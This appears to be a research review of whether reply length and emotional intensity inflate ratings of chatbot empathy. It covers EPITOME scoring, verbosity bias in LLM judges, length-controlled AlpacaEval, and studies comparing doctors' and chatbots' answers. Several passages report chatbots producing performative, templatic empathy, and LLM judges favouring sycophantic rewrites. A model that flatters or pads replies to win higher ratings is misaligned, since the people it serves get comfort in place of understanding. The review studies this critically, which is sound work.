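# Do length and emotional intensity inflate ratings of chatbot empathy?

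## What an empathy rating measures and how length and emotion can distort it

An empathy rating measures how much understanding and care a reply shows, or how understood it makes someone feel. Researchers use these ratings to compare chatbots with one another and with human helpers, and developers can train a chatbot to earn higher ones. A high rating might reflect good understanding, but it might also reflect the reply's length or emotional intensity, neither of which guarantees understanding.

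In an invented example, a nursing student writes to a chatbot, "I failed my exam again and I have to tell my mum tonight. She paid for the course." The chatbot could reply in 18 words: "Telling her sounds harder than the exam right now. Do you want to work out how you'd start?" It could also reply in 55: "Oh no, I'm so incredibly sorry, my heart is breaking for you! Failing an exam is absolutely devastating and your pain is completely valid. You are so strong and so brave, and I truly believe in you. One test can never define your worth, and with a good study plan you will pass next time!"

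The second reply has far more emotional intensity, meaning that its wording expresses stronger feeling, whether or not that suits the student. It also never mentions the conversation she is dreading. Language that sounds caring but does not engage with the person's situation is called performative empathy. A rater who scores the long reply higher may have mistaken performative empathy for real engagement, or may reasonably think that open sympathy has some value for a person who has just failed an exam.

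### What counts as empathy in a written reply

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) defines empathy as understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express. Most researchers divide it into cognitive empathy, which is understanding someone's feelings, perspective or situation, and affective empathy, which is responding to them emotionally. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), studies of language models increasingly score the two separately. Some add compassionate empathy, which *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) describes as being moved to help. Medicine has a similar component. *Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing* cites a definition by Mercer and Reynolds that includes understanding the patient, communicating that understanding and checking it, and acting on it helpfully.

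A chatbot has no face or voice, so it has to convey empathy in words. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a widely used rubric (a list of criteria with a description of each score level) for scoring those words. A response gets 0, 1 or 2 for each of three criteria: emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person feels, and explorations of what the person has left unsaid. For someone about to have an anxiety attack, "I understand how you feel" counts as a weak interpretation. "This must be terrifying" counts as a strong one because it is more specific, even though it is a word shorter. For emotional reactions, the strong level requires the helper to name a feeling ("I feel really sad for you"), so explicit emotion raises the score by design.

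Advice alone scores no points on EPITOME, but Mercer and Reynolds treat helpful action as part of empathy. Two raters using these definitions could therefore disagree about the same reply without either being biased. The long reply to the student would probably get full marks for emotional reaction, and the short one for interpretation. Which reply rates higher overall depends on how the rater combines the scores.

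### Who gives the rating

A recipient rating is a score given by the person who received the reply. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients scored their own doctors on the CARE Measure questionnaire, and higher scores were associated with greater satisfaction and more improvement in symptoms. Recipients know best whether they felt understood, but they are hard to recruit when the subject is distress. Sharma and colleagues scored expressed empathy instead, citing ethical risks in asking recipients.

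Much of the research on chatbots relies on third-party raters, who score conversations they took no part in. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) showed 556 lay raters written replies to short accounts of personal experiences. In the experiment that compared GPT-4 with trained crisis-line responders, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion on a five-point scale and the responders' averaged 3.47. The researchers warn that people receiving the replies might judge them differently. To pick the best human writers for their first two experiments, they had students and assistants rank the candidates partly on emotional salience and level of detail, so they treated both as marks of good empathy from the start.

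Some third-party raters are experts. Quartz reports that health professionals in a 2023 comparison favoured a chatbot's answers to patients over doctors' answers. The median length was 211 words for the chatbot's answers and 52 for the doctors'. The last kind of rater is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare replies. LLM judges are cheap, and most of the methodological work on length is about them.

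These impressions should not all be dismissed as superficial. Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples of psychotherapy clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome. Clients', observers' and therapists' perceptions of empathy predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy, meaning how correctly the therapist read the client. This evidence is correlational and comes from human therapy, but it suggests a link between seeming empathic and helping the client.

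### Why a correlation does not prove a bias

Suppose that in some large set of replies the longer ones get higher ratings. Several things could be going on.

The extra words in a longer reply may add content. A reply that addresses the exam, the money and the mother needs more words than one that addresses only the exam. Outside empathy research, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that concluded that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

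Length may also signal effort. When a busy person writes four paragraphs to a stranger, the stranger can reasonably take the time spent as a sign of care. A chatbot can write four paragraphs as easily as one, so the length of its reply is not a sign of care. The reader may still find the reply comforting, and that comfort may have value, but it is not the same as understanding.

Longer replies may instead get higher ratings merely because their length impresses raters. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A similar error in empathy ratings would be harder to catch because, unlike those questions, empathy has no answer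 key.

Emotional wording can also be useful or empty. It may show the student that the chatbot has registered how bad the day was, or it may add nothing. The right amount varies. Bennett-Weston and Howick (2025), in *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy*, interviewed eight patients and eight practitioners, who said that too little emotion can make an encounter seem devoid of empathy and too much can burden the patient. One patient recalled having to look after the professional who was supposed to be helping. If these views are typical, ratings should rise with emotional intensity and then fall, and a rater whose scores keep rising is not measuring empathy well.

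Verbosity bias is a rater's tendency to score a longer reply higher when the extra length adds nothing of value. It is hard to establish that the extra length adds nothing. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues made an early attempt for LLM judges in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), though their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 leaned towards the longer answer, and almost always chose it when the difference in length was large. The researchers declined to call this a bias because the longer answers might have been better.

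So they turned to a dataset in which people had already chosen between pairs of conversations, and counted how often the judge disagreed with the human choice. Their measure is a subtraction:

*verbosity bias = (disagreement rate when people chose the shorter text) − (disagreement rate when people chose the longer text)*

A value of zero means that the judge matches people equally well in both situations. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Saito and colleagues adapted the formula from research on fairness, but noted that length, unlike gender or race, should sometimes affect a decision. Because the formula takes human choices as the standard, it cannot detect any bias toward length that people and the judge share. This limitation matters a good deal for empathy, and the people in this dataset tended to prefer longer texts.

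### Adjusting for length

Length control means comparing replies of equal length, or removing the effect of length statistically. The best-known statistical version is the one that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

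$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \phi \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \text{instruction}\right)$$

The model term represents which system wrote the answer, and the instruction term represents how hard the task is for the baseline. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the result, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

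Before the correction, telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6% and brought the ranking of models closer to one based on human votes. It did not remove the problem entirely, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still shift a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

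Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a step between the chatbot and its score that should not count. This raises a more basic problem for empathy, because if a chatbot conveys understanding by saying more, length is part of how the empathy reaches the reader. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives the length of one reply and its rating out of five.

| | Shortest reply | Middle reply | Longest reply | Average rating |
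|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 words, 2.0 | 40 words, 2.5 | 60 words, 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot B | 60 words, 3.3 | 80 words, 3.8 | 100 words, 4.3 | 3.8 |

Before adjusting for length, chatbot B is rated 1.3 points higher than the other chatbot. Within each chatbot, replies that are 20 words longer are rated half a point higher, and B's replies are 40 words longer on average. Adjusting for length in a regression therefore reduces B's advantage by 1.0 point, to 0.3.

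If every 20 words acknowledge one more specific thing the user said, and raters reward the acknowledgements, not the length, then the adjustment removes a full point of real understanding. If the extra words are padding and raters simply like long replies, the point removed was bias, and 0.3 is the fair figure. The table is identical in both cases, so no regression on its columns can distinguish them, and someone has to look at what the words contain.

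Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that it can also enlarge or reverse an effect. In their simulation, women with more education had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher, and adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points. These women smoked less, which partly offset the other causes of their higher risk, and the adjustment removed that offset. Similarly, if readers find a chatbot's long answers tiresome, adjusting for length will make it look better than its users think it is. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a developer wants to know. The unadjusted effect shows how people experience the chatbot as it is, and the adjusted effect shows how it would compare at equal length.

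### Matching replies on length

A simpler approach is to compare only replies of the same length. The table has one such pair, at 60 words, and it shows the same gap of 0.3. Matching requires no assumption about how ratings change with length, but it discards most of the data, and the remaining pair may be unusual because it compares A's longest reply with B's shortest.

Regression has the same problem, though it is harder to see. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that adjusting for length requires both systems to produce some replies of comparable length, a condition statisticians call positivity, and that AlpacaEval does not check for it. If one group writes 50-word replies and the other writes 200-word replies, with nothing in between, the regression's estimate of how they would compare at equal length is a guess.

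One remedy is to ask for replies of a set length, but this changes what the ratings measure. A chatbot limited to 60 words has to choose what to acknowledge, and the comparison shows which chatbot chooses better. The ratings provide little evidence about whether the 200-word reply it would normally have written was worth reading.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to change only a reply's length or only its emotional wording and see whether the rating changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features, including length and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They also collected human judgements on 100 rewritten pairs per feature, to compare with those of LLM judges. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Sycophancy is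 not the same as emotional intensity, but the comparison shows that an LLM judge's preference is hard to interpret without knowing what people prefer.

Rewriting a text to change one feature can also change others. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair for length, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day, so it adds information as well as words. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which produce the scores that a chatbot learns to increase in reinforcement learning. When they asked a language model to change whether a film review began with a vowel, it also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling,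 so that difference cancels out. With this correction, the effect of length on several reward models shrank so much that the researchers suspect "length bias" there may be mainly an artefact of cruder comparisons.

The unwanted changes cancel out only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of change in both directions. That is plausible for typos but seems less so for empathy, because a model told to lengthen a reply may add new expressions of understanding, and one told to shorten it may cut the most important sentence.

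*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates the effect of padding from that of content with two sets of answer pairs. In the first, one answer is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call a tie, while one that favors length will pick the padded answer. In the second, one answer is a truncated copy of the other, and the judge should prefer the full answer unless it is biased against length. Current LLM judges differ on the padded pairs, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little verbosity bias in 21 judges on a different benchmark, but neither result concerns empathy.

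The same design would suit the nursing student's case. Researchers could add 37 words of sympathy to one copy of the 18-word reply, and 37 words about how to begin the conversation with her mother to another. They could then ask the student which additions helped, and ask third-party raters to score the original and both longer versions. If she found only the second addition useful but the raters rewarded both equally, it would be hard to explain the extra credit for sympathy as anything but bias.

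## Doctors' and chatbots' answers to patients

In studies that compare doctors' and chatbots' answers to the same patients, raters usually find the chatbot more empathic. In most of these studies, the chatbot's answers are also much longer. Because length, wording and author all differ at once, we can't tell from the overall scores which of them raised the chatbot's ratings, though some details of the studies help separate them.

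### The forum study of 2023

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) made the question prominent. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and verified doctors volunteer answers. They pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and deleted phrases that would have identified it as a chatbot. Health professionals read each question with the doctor's and ChatGPT's answers, in random order and without names. They chose the better answer and rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic). Three people rated each pair, for a total of 585 evaluations.

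The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the doctors' averaged 2.15. Of the chatbot's answers, 45.1% averaged 4 or more, the threshold for being counted as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. Raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. All five raters were co-authors of the paper, nobody had validated the empathy scale, and no patients took part.

The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211, figures that Quartz wrongly gives as medians. The middle half of the doctors' answers ran from 17 to 62 words, and the middle half of the chatbot's from 168 to 245. Ayers and colleagues list as a limitation that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, whereas Quartz states as a fact that the chatbot's advantage came from the difference in length.

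Raters still preferred the chatbot in 71.4% of evaluations when the doctor's answer was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. Doctors' longer answers received higher empathy ratings than their shorter ones, but these ratings were still significantly below the chatbot's.

This rules out the possibility that raters preferred the chatbot only because many doctors wrote just a line or two. It does not show which answers they would prefer at equal length, because the lengths hardly overlap. The longest quarter of the doctors' answers starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's answers ran past 168. Preference for the chatbot may have fallen from 78.6% to 62.0% because raters liked length for its own sake, or because the doctors who wrote more also took more trouble over the person asking. These percentages measure overall preference, which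 depends on the medical information as well as the empathy.

The examples in the paper suggest that length alone does not lead to a high empathy score. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor's 29-word reply began "Sounds like you will be fine" and averaged 2.33 for empathy. The chatbot's reply averaged 4.67. It ran to more than 200 words, opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and ended by calling blindness unlikely. Another person asked about bleeding and a painful swelling. The chatbot also wrote more than 200 words to this person, but it mostly listed possible causes and offered no sympathy. That reply averaged 2.00, lower than the doctor's 29 words about the bleach.

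Raters may also have counted helpfulness as empathy. Among the doctors' answers, ratings for empathy and for quality of information correlated at 0.59. This could be because thorough answers seemed kinder to the raters, or because doctors who care more also explain more.

### What the longer answers contained

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, analysed the content of the answers in 65 of the same exchanges. Eleven research assistants, who did not know that any of the answers came from a chatbot, scored each answer for 13 behaviours from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The table shows the largest differences between the doctors' and the chatbot's answers and, below them, the three behaviours closest to emotional support. The last column shows the difference divided by its standard deviation, where values above 0.8 count as large.

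| Behaviour | Chatbot | Doctors | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Validating emotion or expressing concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praising the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
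| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The chatbot differed from the doctors more in attention and thoroughness than in open emotion. Much of this difference could really benefit patients. But the coding does not separate behaviour from length, because the coders were told to consider how often each behaviour occurred as well as how strongly, and a long answer has more room for all of them. The largest difference was in "hurried or rushed", which is close in meaning to "short".

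Ruben and colleagues also collected new empathy ratings from 1,454 American adults. Each read one question and one answer and rated the answer as if they had asked the question themselves. The chatbot's answers were again rated higher, but by less than the 1.5 points in the original study. The researchers report a gap of 0.65 points in one analysis and about one point in another, and don't explain the discrepancy.

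The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the answer and others that a chatbot had. Participants gave higher ratings when they believed a doctor had written the answer, but they rated the chatbot's answers above the doctors' under either label. So if Ayers's raters sometimes guessed which answer came from the chatbot, guessing probably did not raise the chatbot's ratings.

Ruben and colleagues grouped behaviours that tended to occur together and tested which groups predicted empathy ratings. For the chatbot's answers, two groups predicted higher ratings. One combined validation, reassurance, listening, praise, non-judgemental language and attention to the patient's emotional circumstances. The other combined an unhurried manner with collaborative language. For the doctors' answers, the predictors were a group similar to the first but also including an unhurried manner,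 and a group combining structure with encouragement to follow up. The groups explained 62% of the variation in the doctors' ratings and 22% in the chatbot's.

Medical detail did not predict empathy ratings for either doctors' or chatbots' answers. This is evidence that raters don't simply prefer longer answers, since medical detail takes many words and should have raised the scores if they did. But the evidence is modest, because it comes from 65 answers of each kind and word count was not among the predictors. The effect of seeming unhurried could therefore still be partly an effect of length.

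### Emotional content and reading difficulty

Chatbots might also get higher empathy ratings because their answers express more emotion. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that doctors had answered on iCliniq, a website where people can pay to consult a doctor. They put the same questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two coders labelled the sentences in each answer as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, then ranked the labels by their share of the answer. Neutral had the largest share in nearly every answer.

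| | Doctors | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 51.9 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| US school grade needed to follow the text | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Answers (of 100) with compassion ranked second | 57 | 80 | 51 |

The differences in the last row were not statistically significant, so the chatbots did not clearly devote a larger share of their answers to compassion. But if the share is equal, a longer answer contains more compassion in total. If one sentence in ten is compassionate, a ten-sentence answer has one such sentence and a forty-sentence answer has four. Raters who respond to the total rather than the proportion will therefore favour the chatbot.

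The comparison also slightly favors the doctors. Burns and colleagues had to drop 13 questions from the statistical test because the doctor's answer was neutral throughout and the chatbots almost never wrote such an answer. Gemini's answers were also more likely than the doctors' to have compassion in third place.

Burns and colleagues think the real difference is in how doctors and chatbots express compassion. The doctors tended to write stock sentences such as "I understand your concern", while a chatbot might write "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated". The chatbot's sentence names the feeling, which would earn it a higher score on a rubric like EPITOME. This could plausibly explain the ratings in other studies, but Burns and colleagues could not test it because they collected no empathy ratings.

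Based on the reading scores, longer answers may be harder for patients to read, and professional raters may not notice. The American Medical Association recommends writing for patients at or below a sixth-grade level. Answers from all three sources were above that level, and Gemini's, which were the longest, were the furthest above it.

### A correlation between length and compassion

In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, Muthukumar (2025) found that longer replies scored higher, with length accounting for about 48% of the variation in scores. Thirty people rated three replies to each of nine scenarios, such as telling a patient that the hospital had lost a blood sample and needed another. For each scenario, ChatGPT, Claude and a health professional recruited online each wrote one reply. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, and the professionals averaged 2.6.

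That figure is less decisive than it sounds because it pools the chatbots' replies with the professionals'. The chatbots' replies were longer and raters liked them better, so longer replies would tend to have higher ratings overall even if length made no difference within either group. Analysing length within each source could separate its effect from that of the source, but nine replies per source would provide little data.

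One pair of replies in the paper comes fairly close in length. The scenario asks how to respond to someone who has not understood a concept. The professional wrote 32 words, starting with "I think that you are struggling with this concept", and scored 3.0. Claude wrote 49, starting with "I know this can be a tricky idea to grasp", and scored 4.2. The professional's opening puts the difficulty in the learner, and Claude's puts it in the idea. The 17 extra words may have helped, but the change of emphasis seems a better explanation for a gap of more than a point. (For another scenario Muthukumar lists a length gap of only 37 characters, but the professional's reply and Claude's reply to it, both quoted in the paper, differ by more than 200.)

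### How typical the result is

Two reviews show that most studies, like Ayers's, find chatbots rated more empathetic than health professionals, but usually by a smaller margin. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot earned significantly higher empathy ratings than the professionals. The other two studies were both about dermatology. Across the 13 studies with usable data, the chatbots' pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, so a chatbot's answer would be rated more empathetic than a professional's about 73% of the time. The advantage in Ayers's study was 1.91 standard deviations, the second largest in the pool.

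Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales or counts. In the other, people with multiple sclerosis rated neurologists' and ChatGPT's answers with the validated CARE questionnaire. ChatGPT's advantage in that study was 0.15 standard deviations, or 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest advantage for a chatbot among the pooled studies.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), the more recent review, covers ten studies. Six compared a chatbot's answers directly with doctors', and raters found the chatbot more empathic in five of them. The four that Richter and colleagues could pool gave the chatbot an advantage of 1.02 standard deviations. In the sixth, on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT averaged 3.98 and the doctors 3.95, a difference that was not significant. ChatGPT did worse than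 the doctors on a subset of questions taken from consultations with several turns. Six of the ten studies also appear in Howcroft's review, so the two reviews are not independent. Neither adjusts for length.

The size of the gap depends on which chatbot and which doctors the researchers chose. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese-language answers to autistic patients. ChatGPT averaged 3.64 for empathy, but the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot averaged 3.11, about the same as the doctors' 3.13. Those doctors scored almost a point higher than the ones on Reddit.

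Most of this research used models that developers have since replaced. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health questions from Reddit and again found that replies tagged as coming from physicians drew more negative ratings for empathy. GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy.

### Chatbot answers cut to a doctor's length

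A chatbot told to be brief would be a much better test than any of these comparisons, and one study in Howcroft's review included one. Soroudi and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction, and medical students rated both against answers from plastic surgeons and other clinicians. Howcroft and colleagues report that the full answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians' answers, but the brief ones did not (p = 0.125).

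This suggests that length contributed to the gap, but it does not show that the gap disappears at equal length, since the brief answers still scored somewhat higher than the clinicians'. The study was also very imprecise. In the pooled analysis, GPT-4's advantage over the clinicians could have been anything from −0.09 to 1.75 standard deviations, and a study of that size can easily miss a real difference. Even a clear drop in ratings for the brief answers would have had two possible explanations, because a shorter answer may leave out expressions of understanding as well as padding.

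Howcroft and colleagues also cite Ayers as evidence that restricting a chatbot's length lowers its empathy ratings. But Ayers and colleagues did not restrict the chatbot, and their length analysis only selected the longer answers from doctors. Soroudi's small study is therefore the only comparison of empathy in the review that capped length.

Matching the lengths is not difficult. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. But they were studying trust and whether people could tell the chatbot's answers from the human's, and did not measure empathy.

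Longer medical answers do not always get better ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, doctors outperformed ChatGPT in counselling on medicines, although their answers had a median length of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. But the evaluators recognised almost all of the chatbot's answers as machine-written and may have marked them down for that.

### When people with cancer did the rating

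The strongest counter-evidence was published too late for either review's search. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 people in treatment for cancer rated the empathy of both sets of answers from 1 to 5.

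When the messages asked for an explanation of symptoms or test results, the patients gave the doctors and the chatbot the same median score of 4, but put slightly more of the doctors' answers in the top two categories (62%, against 57% of the chatbot's). The oncologists rated the same answers and put 76% of the chatbot's in the top two categories, but only 6% of the doctors'.

For messages about treatment decisions, the patients gave the doctors' answers a median rating of 4 and the chatbot's 2. The patients put more than half of the chatbot's answers in the bottom two categories. The oncologists again favoured the chatbot, but by a much smaller margin.

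Bai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's long answers created a "false sense of empathy" and left patients unable to find the important points. If so, only the oncologists had a verbosity bias. But the paper gives no word counts, and there are other explanations. The patients also found the chatbot's answers about treatment less complete and far less trustworthy, and an answer that doesn't help with a frightening decision may seem uncaring whatever its length. The doctors also had the advantage of already knowing some of the people they were writing to. Finally, each patient on the panel rated about 425 consultations without pay, which may have made them impatient with long answers.

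Patients do not always rate doctors higher. Richter and colleagues describe a German study in which 64 patients, who did not know the source of each answer, gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 for empathy and doctors 2.70. The experience of cancer may make the patients on Bai's panel better judges than a clinician or a student, but they were also third-party raters, because they were judging answers to other people's messages.

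### Whether a short answer is itself a failure of empathy

The raters who marked doctors down for brevity may have been right. The people in Ayers's study wrote 180 words on average about something that worried them, and a quarter of the doctors replied in 17 words or fewer. A patient could reasonably take such a short reply as a lack of interest. If the raters were right, length should count in the rating, and adjusting for it would excuse the doctors for leaving out what the patient needed.

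*Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (2026) examined 1,100 messages that patients sent to their clinicians through online portals. About half contained an opening for empathy, such as a description of a health problem or of trouble getting care. Clinicians sent 483 replies to these messages, and only 64 of the replies (13.2%) expressed any empathy. Most of the others addressed what the patient had said but added only clinical or procedural information. Low empathy ratings for such replies need not reflect any bias.

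Still, a reply's length doesn't determine whether it expresses empathy. Adding "It makes sense that you're scared about your sight" would have lengthened the doctor's answer about the bleach by nine words, to 38. In Ayers's study, the chatbot's answers were on average 159 words longer than the doctors', far more than an acknowledgement needs. Most of the extra words therefore have to be justified as useful information. Such information can count as empathy under Mercer and Reynolds's definition, which includes helpful action, but raters should then credit it for what it does for the patient.

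Short answers are also weaker evidence about these doctors than they seem. The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and Ruben and colleagues warn that their answers probably do not show how doctors write to their own patients. The doctors on iCliniq averaged 194 words, nearly as many as ChatGPT did in Ayers's study. Burns and colleagues also noticed that a doctor's first reply was often a set of questions. Asking what the person has left unsaid is one of the three things that EPITOME rewards, but a study that rates only the first reply does not include how the doctor would have responded to the answers.

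## Apologies, emojis and stock phrases in highly rated replies

Studies of everyday emotional support are easier to interpret than the medical comparisons because the human writers were trying to be empathic and their replies were often as long as the models'. The researchers also analysed the wording of the replies.

### Words that go with high ratings

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) asked lay people to rate replies to Reddit posts about everyday problems. The models are now out of date, but the study is an early attempt to find out which words raise ratings. In the first of two experiments, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2, Mistral and a research assistant trained in psychology each replied to 15 posts, instructed to write 100 to 150 words. The 193 raters did not know who had written each reply. On a five-point scale for empathy,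 GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 both averaged 4.09, Mistral averaged 3.70, and the research assistant averaged 3.41.

Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for replies with very high and very low empathy. The high-empathy replies averaged 4.14, which was not significantly better than GPT-4's ordinary replies, and the low-empathy replies averaged 2.21. When someone posted about wanting to comfort a heartbroken colleague, the high-empathy reply called this wish "truly touching" and the writer's empathy "a gift in itself". The low-empathy reply said that the colleague would "get over it", so it was dismissive as well as unemotional.

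In the second experiment, 202 people rated only the models' replies to 120 posts. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted a reply's rating from how often it used each of the 200 most common words and two-word phrases and the 20 most common emojis. Emojis had the largest positive weights, although only the broken heart was statistically significant. "Sorry" and "really sorry" also had significant positive weights, as did "valid" and "understanding".

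The regression is weak evidence that raters reward open sympathy. Only Llama 2 used emojis, so their weights may reflect something else about its chatty style. Mistral apologised the most and had the lowest ratings, so apologies are not enough to make a reply seem empathic. With about 220 features in the regression, around 11 would pass the usual 5% test by luck, and those that passed include "day" and "relationship". The regression's predictions were also off by 0.44 points on average, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

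Length may also have affected the ratings. Llama 2's replies averaged 219 words, GPT-4's 186 and Mistral's 137, so the two highest-rated models were the two that exceeded the word limit. The regression did not include word count, so it cannot show whether length mattered. However, Llama 2's replies were longer than GPT-4's on average and were not rated higher.

Professionals may not like emojis, even if lay raters do. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists mostly reacted badly to a chatbot's emojis, and most were unsure how a client would interpret them. The therapists also found shorter replies more conversational and closer to how people write messages.

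### The template behind most models' replies

Word counts do not show what a sentence does, since "sorry" can open a careful reply or an empty one. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each phrase by its function, using ten "tactics". The examples below are invented replies to the nursing student who failed her exam.

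| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | I'm so sorry. |
| Empowerment | You're strong enough to have this conversation. |
| Validation | Anyone would dread telling her. |
| Information | Many colleges allow another attempt. |
| Paraphrasing | She paid for the course, and you have to tell her tonight. |
| Reappraisal | This is a setback, and it doesn't decide your career. |
| Self-disclosure | I failed my second-year exams too. |
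| Advice | Tell her early in the evening. |
| Assistance | I can help you plan what to say. |
| Questioning | What are you most afraid she'll say? |

Their first study used 101 Reddit posts. Three models wrote one reply to each, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies between them. The researchers asked the people to reply as a close friend would, at any length, and gave the models a limit of 150 words. Three human coders developed the labels, and 500 lay people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The second study used 1,000 posts and three newer models. For the human replies, the researchers took the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. Nobody rated these replies for empathy.

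| Writer | Average words | Empathy rating (1–5) | Replies that fit the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | | |
| People with psychology-related degrees | 234 | 3.71 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 | 90% |
| *Second study* | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 183 | not rated | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 179 | not rated | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | not rated | 83% |
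| Qwen3 | 120 | not rated | 60% |

The ratings in the first study are good evidence that length does not explain the models' whole advantage. The people wrote as much as GPT-4 Turbo and far more than the other two models, but their ratings were about half a point lower. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 87 more words than Llama 3.1 and scored only 0.04 points higher. Raters might still have favoured the longer replies within each writer's set, but Gueorguieva and colleagues do not report testing this.

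In the template, a reply may open with an emotional expression such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases what the person wrote and validates their feelings, in either order and any number of times. After an optional line of sympathy or encouragement, it gives advice and information and connects them to the person's situation. It next offers comfort through validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, and then alternates between advice and comfort. A shorter reply also fits if it follows the sequence from the start but stops early. In the models' replies that fit, the template accounted for 81% to 92% of the sequence of tactics.

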